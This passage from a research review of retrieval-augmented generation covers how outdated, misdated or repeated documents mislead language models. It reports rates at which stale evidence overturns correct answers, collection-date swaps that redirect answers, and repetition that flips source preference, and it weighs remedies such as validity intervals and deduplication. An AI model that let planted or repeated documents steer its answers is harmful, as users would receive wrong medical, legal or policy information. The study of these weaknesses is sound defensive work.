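The other six dates are clues at best. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research showing that most updates to web pages are minor but still reset the "last updated" date. A collection date is even less informative. As Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, a crawler may fetch the official version of a page one day and an older mirror of it the next. A signed timestamp shows only when someone signed the file.

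### A refund period that changes from 30 to 60 days

When a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", a similarity search scores both versions almost equally, according to Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

Suppose the shop's old policy, document A, has given customers 30 days to return goods since 1 January 2024. The new policy, document B, gives them 60 days. The shop published B on 10 May 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. The crawler collected B on 2 July and A, from an old address, on 5 September. A model that has retrieved both then answers the same question about three dates.

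| How the system chooses | 15 March 2025 | 1 June 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recently collected | 30 | 30 | 30 (wrong) |
| Most recently published | 60 (wrong) | 60 (wrong) | 60 |
| Most recently published by the question date | 30 | 60 (wrong) | 60 |
| In force on the question date | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A system that relies on publication dates will get the question about 1 June wrong, because B was already on the website that day but A was still in force.

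Suppose document A expires on 1 July 2025, but only document B gives that date. A system that retrieves A alone cannot tell that it has expired. A missing end date doesn't show that a document is still in force, so the system should search for a successor before treating the document as current.

Knowing both intervals may still not settle a particular case. A customer who bought a coat on 20 June and returns it on 10 August is on day 51. The answer depends on whether B covers all returns made after 1 July or only purchases made after that date. If the passage omits the clause that specifies this, the model should look for it in the full document.

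Xu tested retrieval from an invented collection of company policies, using questions about past dates. Choosing documents by similarity alone found the right version for 1 of 60 questions. Adding each document's age and its validity on the date asked about to the score raised that to 43. The benchmark is small and artificial, with unusually clear version histories, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real archives.

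### When the older document is the right one

Questions about the past are common. An accountant correcting a 2023 tax return needs the 2023 rules, and a court may need the terms that applied when two companies signed a contract. Programmers often need old documentation because they run old software. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked a standard retrieval system about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The setting was not added until version 2.1. The system ranked the page for version 2.0 last of seven because the later pages described the setting and so resembled the question more.

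A document's date doesn't always show which software version it covers. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. Someone using 3.8 needs the 3.8 documentation regardless of its date.

An update can also introduce an error. Suppose an employee at the shop mistypes "60 days" as "6 days" and a colleague corrects it a week later. During that week, the older revision is the accurate one. If a policy changes this much without an announcement, a model should check the page against the shop's other publications before relying on it.

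A change replaces a rule from a certain date and leaves the old version valid for earlier dates, whereas a correction means that the old text was wrong all along. If B had said that 30 days was a misprint for 60, the right answer for all three dates in the table would be 60 days. Words such as "with effect from" and "corrected" help to distinguish the two cases, so a system that cuts documents into passages should keep them in the same passage as the rule.

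### How often an outdated document overturns a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues assembled 317 knowledge reversals, cases in which an official source changed its position. The cases cover medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and the policies of online platforms (70). Each includes a question, its current and former answers, and a piece of evidence for each answer from a dated official source.

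The researchers first asked each model the questions without any document. They kept only those it answered correctly, added the outdated evidence and asked again. Their measure of "stale-document poisoning" is

P = answers that became wrong / answers that were right without a document

Despite the name, nobody has to plant anything. The evidence was true when its issuer published it.

The medical evidence, with only a neutral heading and its year, overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's 53 correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's 51. With an added instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

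Calling the old evidence "most current" also raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, even without the instruction to follow it, but had little effect on Llama. An operator who puts a heading like "latest documentation" above every retrieved passage may therefore be making some models perform worse.

The next table shows P for four open-weight models that received the instruction to follow the document.

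| Domain | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 76% | 85% | 66% | 91% |
| Law | 62% | 61% | 20% | 35% |
| Software | 35% | 25% | 29% | 17% |
| Platform policy | 54% | 41% | 42% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the domain, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers and 12 of its 46 correct legal answers. The samples for software and platform policy were too small to give reliable rates.

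Up-to-date evidence had an equally strong effect in the right direction. It corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers that the open models had got wrong, and it never made a correct answer wrong. The models evidently followed whichever version they received.

Two features of the experiment limit how far the rates apply to real systems. The "document" was a single line with a year and a recommended action, so the models had no surrounding text that might have revealed its age. Also, a model that follows an outdated document after being told to is partly just obeying the instruction. The rates of 30% and 37% are therefore better estimates of how readily these models follow an outdated document without being told to. The higher rates are still relevant because operators often tell models to answer only from the documents provided.

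The researchers also asked the two smaller models whether each piece of medical evidence was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated items superseded, but also 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones. Qwen2.5-7B was better calibrated, calling 76 of the outdated items uncertain and 86 of the up-to-date ones current. Qwen was later told to follow the document when answering 49 questions whose evidence it had called uncertain, and it still got 36 wrong. It behaved like the models that noticed an impossible confidence interval and used the figure anyway.

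A model's own knowledge is also less reliable for detecting recent changes. Nearly all of the 12 models in the medical comparison were close to perfect on reversals from years before their training. On recent reversals, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, though the recent questions may also have been harder.

### Moving only the question date

The old and new evidence recommend different things, so P does not show whether a model considers time at all. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals with a clear end date and held the old evidence fixed. They changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, from one when the evidence still applied to one when it no longer did. Their second measure is

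G = share of old answers while the evidence applies − share of old answers afterwards

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. A model that gives the old answer to 48 of 50 questions before the change and 42 of 50 after it scores 0.96 − 0.84 = 0.12.

| Information in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
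| Dates only | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| End of validity in a sentence | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| End of validity in a small table | 0.42 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on 6 of the 50 reversals and Llama-3.1-70B on 7. When the prompt stated when the evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on all 50, whether that information was in a sentence or a table. Llama-3.1-70B switched correctly on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

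Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply a validity rule but do not reliably infer it from ordinary dates. The first claim is well supported, but the second is a little harsh, because the prompt with dates alone omits the one fact needed to find the switching point. A person who had never heard of the new guideline could not have found that point either. The low scores are better evidence that publication dates are a poor substitute for periods of validity.

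In the two large models, the researchers also copied the internal activity at the question date from a prompt where the evidence was valid into one where it had expired. This restored most of the model's preference for the old answer. Copying the activity at the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. These results, from at most 20 questions per model, suggest that the models check a stated end date by simply comparing it with the question date. A system can make that comparison easy by stating both dates in full.

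### What happens when collection dates change places

Oh and colleagues gave models two versions of a page, one of which had the right answer, and showed when each was last revised. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. A revision of his Wikipedia page from August 2024 lists the Columbus Blue Jackets, and one from 8 July 2025 lists the Boston Bruins, which is the correct answer for that date.

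Each revision also had a collection date. The researchers explained in the prompt that this was only the date someone fetched the page. In one condition, the newer revision's collection date was 16 July, the date in the question, and the older revision's was 17 July. In the other condition, the researchers swapped the two collection dates and kept the texts, revision dates and question the same.

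Across 595 Wikipedia pages, exchanging the collection dates of the older and newer revisions cut Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 77.1% to 28.3% and Phi-4's from 51.0% to 3.7%. All five open-weight models in the main test lost between 37.6 and 51.4 points, mostly because they switched to the older answer, evidently because the older revision now had the collection date that matched the question. In a variant where neither date matched exactly, four of the five still lost 28 to 39 points when the older revision had the closer date. Qwen2.5-7B was almost unaffected, so the results don't show that models simply pick the nearest date. When both collection dates were months after the question, exchanging them had little effect.

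Instructing the five models not to choose by collection date hardly helped, and they still lost 38 to 51 points on 128 other pages. The loss was even larger on invented records, at 92 to 96 points, so it does not require the models to have memorized the old answer in training.

Letting a model reason before answering sometimes helped. It reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points, but Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8 points even with reasoning.

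On the Wikipedia pages, neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 lost more than 2.3 points, and losses that small could be chance. On invented records, Fable lost 14.1 points at its low-effort setting, mostly because it gave longer answers that failed an exact-match test. Only one of its 256 answers in the harder condition gave the old value alone.

This confusion therefore seems to have largely disappeared from the strongest recent models, while older and smaller open-weight models remain very prone to it. The experiment cannot show whether newer training or reasoning caused the improvement, because both frontier models always reason. It also does not show that they would resist stale-document poisoning. In Oh's test, the model had both versions and only needed to use the right dates, whereas in Ahmed's it had one old version and no sign of a replacement. The newest model Ahmed tested was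 GPT-5.5, so it is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 would do better on that test.

For weaker models, the simplest precaution is to keep collection dates in the system's log and out of the prompt. Showing the actual collection date lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with omitting it, though the difference was statistically clear in only three of the five models. An operator can repeat the date swap on its own documents. If the answers change, the model is using collection dates as evidence of validity.

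### Do re-rankers prefer new documents or old ones?

A re-ranker may determine which version of a document the model sees, and two studies of re-rankers seem to disagree. Fang and colleagues found a bias towards new documents. They had seven language models sort 100 passages per question, then added invented publication dates a year apart, with the newest date on the lowest-ranked passage. When the models sorted the passages again, the top ten were 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, and some passages moved by dozens of places. In a separate test, they took pairs of equally relevant passages and dated the one the model preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025. This reversed 9% of Qwen2.5-72B's preferences and 25% of Llama 3 8B's.

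*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias towards old documents. It tested 19 re-rankers on questions about the latest state of a fact, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one correct Wikipedia passage and 50 wrong ones, all with timestamps. Of the wrong passages ranked above the correct one, 84% to 98% were obsolete, depending on the re-ranker. This percentage also depends on how many of the 50 were obsolete to begin with, so it is weaker evidence of a preference for old text than it looks.

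The findings are compatible, since neither group of re-rankers used dates to work out whether a passage applied. Fang's team added dates that had no bearing on the passages, and the models still gave them some weight. An's team used questions for which dates mattered a great deal, but the re-rankers gave them too little weight compared with similarity. Fang's team tested models from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3, and the larger ones were generally less affected.

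The wording of the question also mattered. The best re-ranker in An's test, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66.3 out of 100 when the question asked for the "most recent" coach, but 58.5 when only the present tense showed that the user wanted the current one. A system can avoid some of this loss by adding an explicit date to the question before searching.

### Giving new documents a higher score

The simplest remedy is to score newer documents higher. In Ahmed's re-ranker, half of a document's main score came from its similarity to the question and half from its year, with a small bonus for language about supersession. In tests on sets of one up-to-date document and two outdated ones, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. In law, GPT-4o's rate fell from 70% to 61%, so most of the problem remained. The benefit was small or absent without dates.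 When the dates were incorrect, the re-ranker never selected the up-to-date document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

Recency scores can also worsen rankings for questions whose answers don't change. An and colleagues tested TempRALM, which adds a time score to similarity. It raised the ranking score from 62.4 to 77.8 for changing facts but cut it from 60.9 to 40.3 for unchanging ones.

Rewriting the re-ranker's instructions improved the balance between its scores for changing and unchanging facts. A language model diagnosed ranking errors and revised the instruction, and the researchers kept the versions with the best trade-offs. One instruction raised the score for changing facts to 79.2 and lowered the score for unchanging ones only slightly, to 59.4. Another improved both, to 68.9 and 62.3. The method requires reliable timestamps but no retraining. Every FRESCO question asks about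 the present, so the benchmark cannot be used to detect a re-ranker that wrongly prefers new documents for questions about the past.

### Keeping versions apart

A filter removes documents from the wrong period or version before the system ranks the rest by similarity. In VersionRAG, a model identifies which document and version a question concerns, and the system searches only that version. The system also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences, because there may be no single document that answers a question such as "When did the developers add this feature?" For example, the documentation for version 3.13 might describe a feature that the 3.12 documentation doesn't mention, without including when it was added.

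Stuhlmann and colleagues tested VersionRAG on software documentation and on amended British statutes. Plain retrieval answered 34% to 58% of the software questions correctly, depending on the model, and VersionRAG answered 84% to 94%. On the statutes, plain retrieval scored 21% to 26% and VersionRAG scored 68% to 75%.

Most of the gain came from an ordinary filter on version labels. With GPT-5.4-mini, the filter reached 85.5% on software, compared with 40.5% for plain retrieval and 94.4% for the full system. An operator whose users rarely ask when something changed could use the filter alone. The full system needs a model call for each version and another for each pair of consecutive versions. In total, these calls used slightly fewer tokens than the collection contains.

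Version labels do not show when a document is valid. The researchers did not test dates of entry into force, and the system cannot convert "the third quarter of 2023" into a version number. It also assumes that versions follow one another in a single line, although developers often maintain several at once. In the refund example, a version filter would find B but would not show that B did not apply on 1 June.

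### Storing the period of validity

*NUGGETINDEX* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) breaks documents into short statements and records a period of validity for each. The start date comes from an expression such as "since 2019" or, if there is none, from the document's date. The end date stays open until the text, a later revision or a newer statement sets it. The system also marks each statement as active, deprecated (replaced by a later one) or contested. For a given question date, it retrieves only statements that are valid on that date and not deprecated.

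On questions about facts that change over time, the share of retrieved facts that were valid at the question date rose from 84.0% to 93.1%, and the share of answers with inconsistent facts fell from 16.1% to 7.2%. Processing the test collection cost $1.32. However, the share of relevant facts that the system found fell from 49.7% to 34.3%, although the paper reports "no recall loss". Switching off the validity filter recovered most of the missing facts. A cruder filter that kept only documents dated within 180 days of the question date found 0.2% of the relevant facts, as one would expect when a document's date is treated as its period of validity.

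The automatic rules could mishandle the refund policy in several ways. If the system missed the words "from 1 July", it would start B's validity at the document's date and give the wrong answer for 1 June. It could also mistake a corrected misprint for a change of policy, a risk the researchers acknowledge for sources with revision histories. The system also requires at least two independent sources before a newer statement replaces an older one. This protects the index against a stray error, but a shop announces its own refund policy once, so the index would probably mark both periods as contested even though the shop, which sets the policy, had settled the matter. One notice from the body that makes a rule should be enough to replace the older version.

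### Which remedy to use

Oh and colleagues tested a rule that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For each question, software selected the latest revision dated no later than the question date and gave the model only that revision. On questions about the earlier date, this improved accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points over supplying both revisions. However, the rule can discard later corrections, and it gives the wrong answer for 1 June in the refund example. Using effective dates instead of revision dates would fix that example.

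The studies measured different things, so the gains in this table are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Measured gain | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recency re-ranking (Ahmed and colleagues) | 4.6 to 10.0 points fewer overturned answers | Selects outdated documents when dates are wrong |
| Rewritten re-ranker instruction (An and colleagues) | Ranking score on changing facts up from 62.4 to 79.2 | Small loss on unchanging facts, no test on past dates |
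| Version filter (Stuhlmann and colleagues) | Accuracy up from 40.5% to 85.5% with GPT-5.4-mini | Needs correct version labels |
| Validity intervals (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | Facts valid at the question date up from 84.0% to 93.1% | Finds fewer of the relevant facts |
| Latest revision by the question date (Oh and colleagues) | 15.0 to 30.9 points on earlier-date questions | Can discard later corrections |
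| End of validity stated in the prompt (Ahmed and colleagues) | G up from 0.12–0.14 to 0.94–1.00 in two large models | Someone must know the end date, and small models gain much less |

The results favour recording each document's period of validity when it is indexed and applying it by rule. The system would identify the date the question is about, exclude versions that were not in force then, and give the model the remaining passage with its validity dates. The exclusion step matters most for small models, which often misapply an end date even when the prompt states it. If the end date is unknown, the system should look for a successor in the issuer's register and tell the model whether it found one. A recency bonus makes sense only as a fallback for questions about the present. None of the studies tested all these steps together.

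### Retracted papers and overturned judgments

A document can stop being reliable because of an event recorded elsewhere. For example, a journal may retract, or withdraw, a paper because its findings are unreliable, while copies without a retraction notice remain online. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%. When the models did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it, sometimes in detail.

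Among 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted, the models wrongly labeled an article as retracted only 28 times when given titles and abstracts and 55 times when given full texts. A "retracted" label is therefore worth following up, but a "sound" label is worth very little because the models also give it to most retracted papers. The remedy is to check a register of retractions when the question is asked, since the journal may have retracted the paper after the system indexed it.

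Whether a document was replaced or retracted also matters for questions about the past. A replaced refund policy is still the right answer for the dates when it applied, but a retracted medical finding is as poorly supported for 2015 as it is for today. The finding may still help explain what doctors believed in 2015.

Court judgments pose a similar problem on a larger scale. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. If a search returned five lower-court decisions at random, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one had been reversed. The 7.8% figure excludes decisions that a court overrules in another case. Commercial legal databases flag overturned cases, but the paper describes detecting them automatically as an unsolved research problem.

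The system's designers therefore had it search the defenders' own briefs, internal documents and public directives instead of all case law. Some of these documents contain alerts about overturned cases. Lawyers have to keep the alerts up to date, and the search no longer returns precedents directly. But the search can give the model an explicit statement that a case no longer applies, which the case itself cannot contain.

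Courts often overrule a judgment on one point and leave the rest standing. Medical guidance may likewise be narrowed for some patients and kept for others. If the index flagged the whole judgment as overruled, the model would discard law that still applies, and without any flag it would rely on the overruled point. The index should flag the specific point and give the date and name of the later case, so that the model can check what that case changed.

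## Telling independent confirmation from repetition

Once a model has a current document from a competent issuer, it may look for others that agree. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the sources could have disagreed. Suppose a driver posts that a storm has blocked a mountain road. A second driver who goes there might find the road clear, so her report that it is blocked is further evidence. Someone who copies the first post from home adds no evidence, because the copy would match the original whether or not the road was blocked.

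Copies are still useful for checking integrity, but a match doesn't make the content any more likely to be true.

### Two witnesses or one

Suppose the highways agency lists the road as open. The agency is right 90% of the time and drivers' posts are right 70% of the time. Without any of these sources, the model would consider "open" and "blocked" equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

P(open) = 0.9a / (0.9a + 0.1b)

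where a is the probability that all the posts would report the road blocked if it were open, and b is the probability that they would do so if it were blocked.

| Posts reporting the road blocked | a | b | P(open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post and its exact copy | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.27 / 0.34 = 79% |
| Two posts, the second a copy with probability one half | (0.3 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.195 | (0.7 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.595 | 0.1755 / 0.235 = 75% |
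| Two independent posts | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.081 / 0.13 = 62% |
| Three independent posts | 0.3³ = 0.027 | 0.7³ = 0.343 | 0.0243 / 0.0586 = 41% |

A model that mistakes a copied report for an independent one lowers its confidence in the agency's answer from 79% to 62% without any new evidence. But reports from three drivers who went there themselves should outweigh the agency's, so always siding with the official source would also be a mistake.

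The error is larger when a question has many possible answers, because independent people rarely hit on the same wrong one. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give each source a weight of nA/(1 − A), where A is its accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong answers, all equally likely. They then multiply the weights of independent sources that agree. Suppose the question is which of eleven villages the storm cut off, so n is 10. The agency's answer has a probability of 74% against one post and its copy, but only 14% against two independent posts.

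Sources can share an error without copying each other, as when two drivers rely on the same outdated road sign. Independence also depends on the claim. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that two articles may rely on the same measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another.

### How one report becomes many

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies at other outlets and found one for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out most of the collection and so missed many matching articles. They classified 150 of the matched pairs with help from an AI assistant. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same news agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, in 22 they had licensed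 the same material, and in 8 they had reproduced the same press release. One pair came from a site that republishes other outlets' articles. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

One clinical trial often produces several papers. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, therefore tells reviewers to link all reports of a trial and treat them as one study.

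A retrieval system can create the same problem when it splits a document into passages. Liu and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. A long report that reaches the model as four passages may therefore influence it more than a short page that is equally good evidence.

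Machine-written pages are harder to recognise as repetition because their wording differs. Even pages written by different models may not be independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite evidence that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. In the extreme case, a model retrieves pages it wrote itself and treats them as confirming its prior. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this by putting a model's own writing among the documents it retrieves. On editorial questions, answers became more alike as the simulation ran, and every model cited its own pages disproportionately often. The simulation shows how this can happen, but does not measure how many such pages real searches return.

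### Showing the same table twice

Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that the 13 models they tested preferred government agencies to social media accounts. They also tested whether repetition could reverse that preference. They set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The last column gives the average change in source preference compared with showing one table from one social media account.

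| Social media side | Accounts | Copies of the table | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different accounts | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| The same table twice from one account | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |
| One table naming both accounts | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |

All 13 models switched to the social media version whenever its table appeared twice, even if both copies named the same account. When two accounts shared a single copy of the table, the models generally still preferred the government version. They responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many sources supplied it. It is defensible to ignore the second account, since identical tables from two strangers were probably copied, but not to shift by 30 points because one account appears twice.

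The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one table appeared twice. The training rewarded it for giving the same answer probabilities with and without the repetition, and for staying close to the original model when nothing was repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the repetition effect by 79.2% (from 45.9 to 9.55 points) when the government table was set against an unattributed one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The reduction was 78.3% against social media accounts. The training examples had included neither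 governments nor social media, so the effect of the training extended to new kinds of source. However, all the repeated tables were identical, so the test doesn't show whether the model still gives credit to independent sources that agree in different words.

### Recognising a shared origin and ignoring it

Metales and colleagues asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. Phi4, a small open-weight model, accepted false claims 21% of the time when given a single report and 90% of the time when given three identical reprints from different outlets. Adding a note that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference (82%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. The note should have returned that rate to about 64%, since the three reports were really one, but with the note Gemini accepted none of the claims, true or false.

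A more recent model made the error with real medical papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 the main paper from STRIVE, a trial of a migraine drug, and asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial. It answered correctly all ten times. But when asked in a separate task to weigh the main paper together with a later analysis of STRIVE, it counted the later analysis as independent corroboration all five times. The same happened with treatments for asthma and kidney disease.

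Labeling each paper with its trial and instructing the model to combine the evidence by trial reduced the error rate from four in five to zero on two further topics. GPT-5.5 still gave credit to the independent trial. The repeated calls used the same inputs, so the evidence covers only five topics. Smaller models gave mixed results.

The strongest models can work out how much correlated reports should count if they are given the numbers. Shao and colleagues built 2,976 artificial problems in which two sources each sent three reports. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly the errors in one source's reports were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every problem. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three fully dependent reports as about 2.9 independent ones.

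A retrieval system seldom has those numbers. In an exploratory test that described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. The exact answers required figures the models hadn't received, so the misses aren't necessarily reasoning errors.

Consulting several models doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same material. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and under review by a judge with access to the original material. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) measures the overconfidence that repetition can cause. A 95% interval based on one report contained the true value 94% of the time. When the calculation treated 32 reports derived from the same evidence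 as independent, the interval became so narrow that it contained the true value only 26% of the time.

### Finding copies by their shared errors

Database researchers have long faced a similar problem when merging data from many websites, a task called truth discovery. To detect copying, they rely most on shared errors, because two accurate websites will agree on many facts without any contact but are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

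Dong and colleagues' formulas show how strong this clue is. Suppose two websites are each right 70% of the time, each entry has ten possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its entries.

| Observation | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct value | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.658 | 1.3 |
| Same wrong value | 0.3 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.009 | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.009 = 0.242 | 27 |

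Two shared errors therefore multiply the odds of copying by more than 700, while two shared correct values not quite double them.

Using this clue requires knowing which values are wrong, which is what the program is meant to determine. Dong and colleagues solve this with a program that first assumes all websites are equally accurate and estimates which ones copy. It then recounts the votes, including only the part of each website's vote that is probably independent, and uses the result to re-estimate each website's accuracy. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

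A test of the method used lists of authors for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookshops, and 100 of the results were checked against the books' covers. A simple majority vote was right for 71% of the books. Accounting for the bookshops' accuracy alone raised this to 79%, for copying alone to 83%, and for both to 87%. A vote among the ten bookshops that others copied most was right only 58% of the time, so being widely copied is not a sign of accuracy.

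*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds a way to identify websites that copy only some of their entries. A copier's accuracy on the entries it shares with another site tends to differ from its accuracy on the rest. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared errors fails when websites copy from a good source, because there are few errors to share. Copying through an intermediary is also harder to detect.

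These methods need many entries from each website, but a model answering one question sees only a few passages. An operator could compute the probabilities of copying for the whole index in advance. The model itself can look for a shared oddity, such as the same misspelt name or unusual wrong figure.

### Wording, names and timing

Comparing the articles' text is a simpler way to detect repetition. The detector used by Metales and colleagues measures how many five-word sequences two articles share. It recognised 92% of reprints after the researchers had removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it recognised none of the rewritten versions.

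To detect rewrites, the researchers measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in the later article were missing from the earlier one. A reporter who investigates independently usually finds another witness or figure, while a rewriter mostly keeps the original ones. The test counted the later article as a copy if less than 40% of these items were new. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and 74% when the rewriter invented extra details. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught 11 of 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because the journalists had usually added their own material.

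Publication order helps identify the original if the dates are genuine. Metales and colleagues also suggest checking agency credits, who owns each outlet, and whether one article follows another within hours. A system has to store this information with every passage. Even then, it is sometimes impossible to tell from the text whether two reports are independent. Two drivers may both post "road blocked at the pass" because one copied the other or because both saw it. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the origins from text alone when identical words could have arisen either way.

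### What removing duplicates costs

Removing exact duplicates takes little compute and is fairly safe. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, after a human audit, the estimated share of answers that changed materially was below 5% for each of four commercial models. Deduplication has little effect on clean collections, since only 0.16% of 22.2 million benchmark passages were redundant, but business documents contain more repetition.

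Removing near-copies and rewrites has larger benefits and larger drawbacks. Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles, used both of their detectors to group the articles, and showed phi4 one report from each group. Its acceptance of false claims changed as follows.

| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
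| Machine rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| Machine rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |

The result for reprints makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those articles. With grouping, the model also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims. Grouping did not help against sources that coordinate without copying, as networks of sites built to influence models can. The researchers tested the real articles only on these two small models, which read the inserted claim and not the whole article, so we don't yet know how current frontier models handle syndicated news.

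Independent reports can look like copies because accurate reporters give the same names and dates. Treating the reports of two drivers who both saw the blocked road as one would move the agency's answer from 62% back up to 79%, an error as large as counting a copy twice. Reports from one source can also contain separate evidence. If a ministry runs three surveys, each has its own sampling error. Shao and colleagues calculate that if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones.

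In tests, an instruction to count each source only once made Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worse when one source's reports had independent errors, adding about a third to the error that even a perfect reasoner would make. When the reports were fully dependent, the instruction didn't affect those two models and helped Haiku 5.5. A blanket instruction like this therefore suits weaker models and collections full of copies.

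Requiring two unrelated sources for every claim is too strict. In the news experiment, this rule rejected the half of the true claims that only one group of articles reported. Scoring documents higher for agreeing with one another may instead favour a wrong majority, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConflictRAG*. Their system includes such a score, but removing it lowered the accuracy of source selection by only 2.1%.

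Schuster and colleagues caution against removing duplicates without considering their source. If a ministry and an anonymous account publish the same text, a program that keeps whichever copy it finds first may discard the official one. It is safer to group the copies, keep the issuer's version and record the others. The system can then give a capable model all the passages under a heading for each origin, as in the test with GPT-5.5. It should give a weaker model that ignores these headings only one passage per group. If the system can't determine whether two passages share an origin, it should tell the model, which should give the second passage partial weight, as in the 75% case.

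An operator can test whether a system mistakes repetition for confirmation by adding a copy of one retrieved passage under a different web address and asking the same question again. If the answer changes or becomes more confident, the system is counting copies. In ordinary logs, a sign of this is an answer that cites "several sources" whose passages share an agency credit or an unusual mistake.

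## Recognising planted documents

Between 2000 and 2005, someone planted 29 forged documents in 12 files at the British National Archives, according to The Irish Times' *Writer based books on forged national archive files*. Three history books by one author relied on them for sensational claims, including that British agents murdered the SS chief Heinrich Himmler on Winston Churchill's orders. Tests first exposed five forgeries. According to The National Archives' catalogue, investigators then tested 24 more documents that the author had cited, and these were forged too. Prosecutors decided in 2006 not to take the case to court. The archive's spokeswoman declined to speculate about who had planted the papers, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald.

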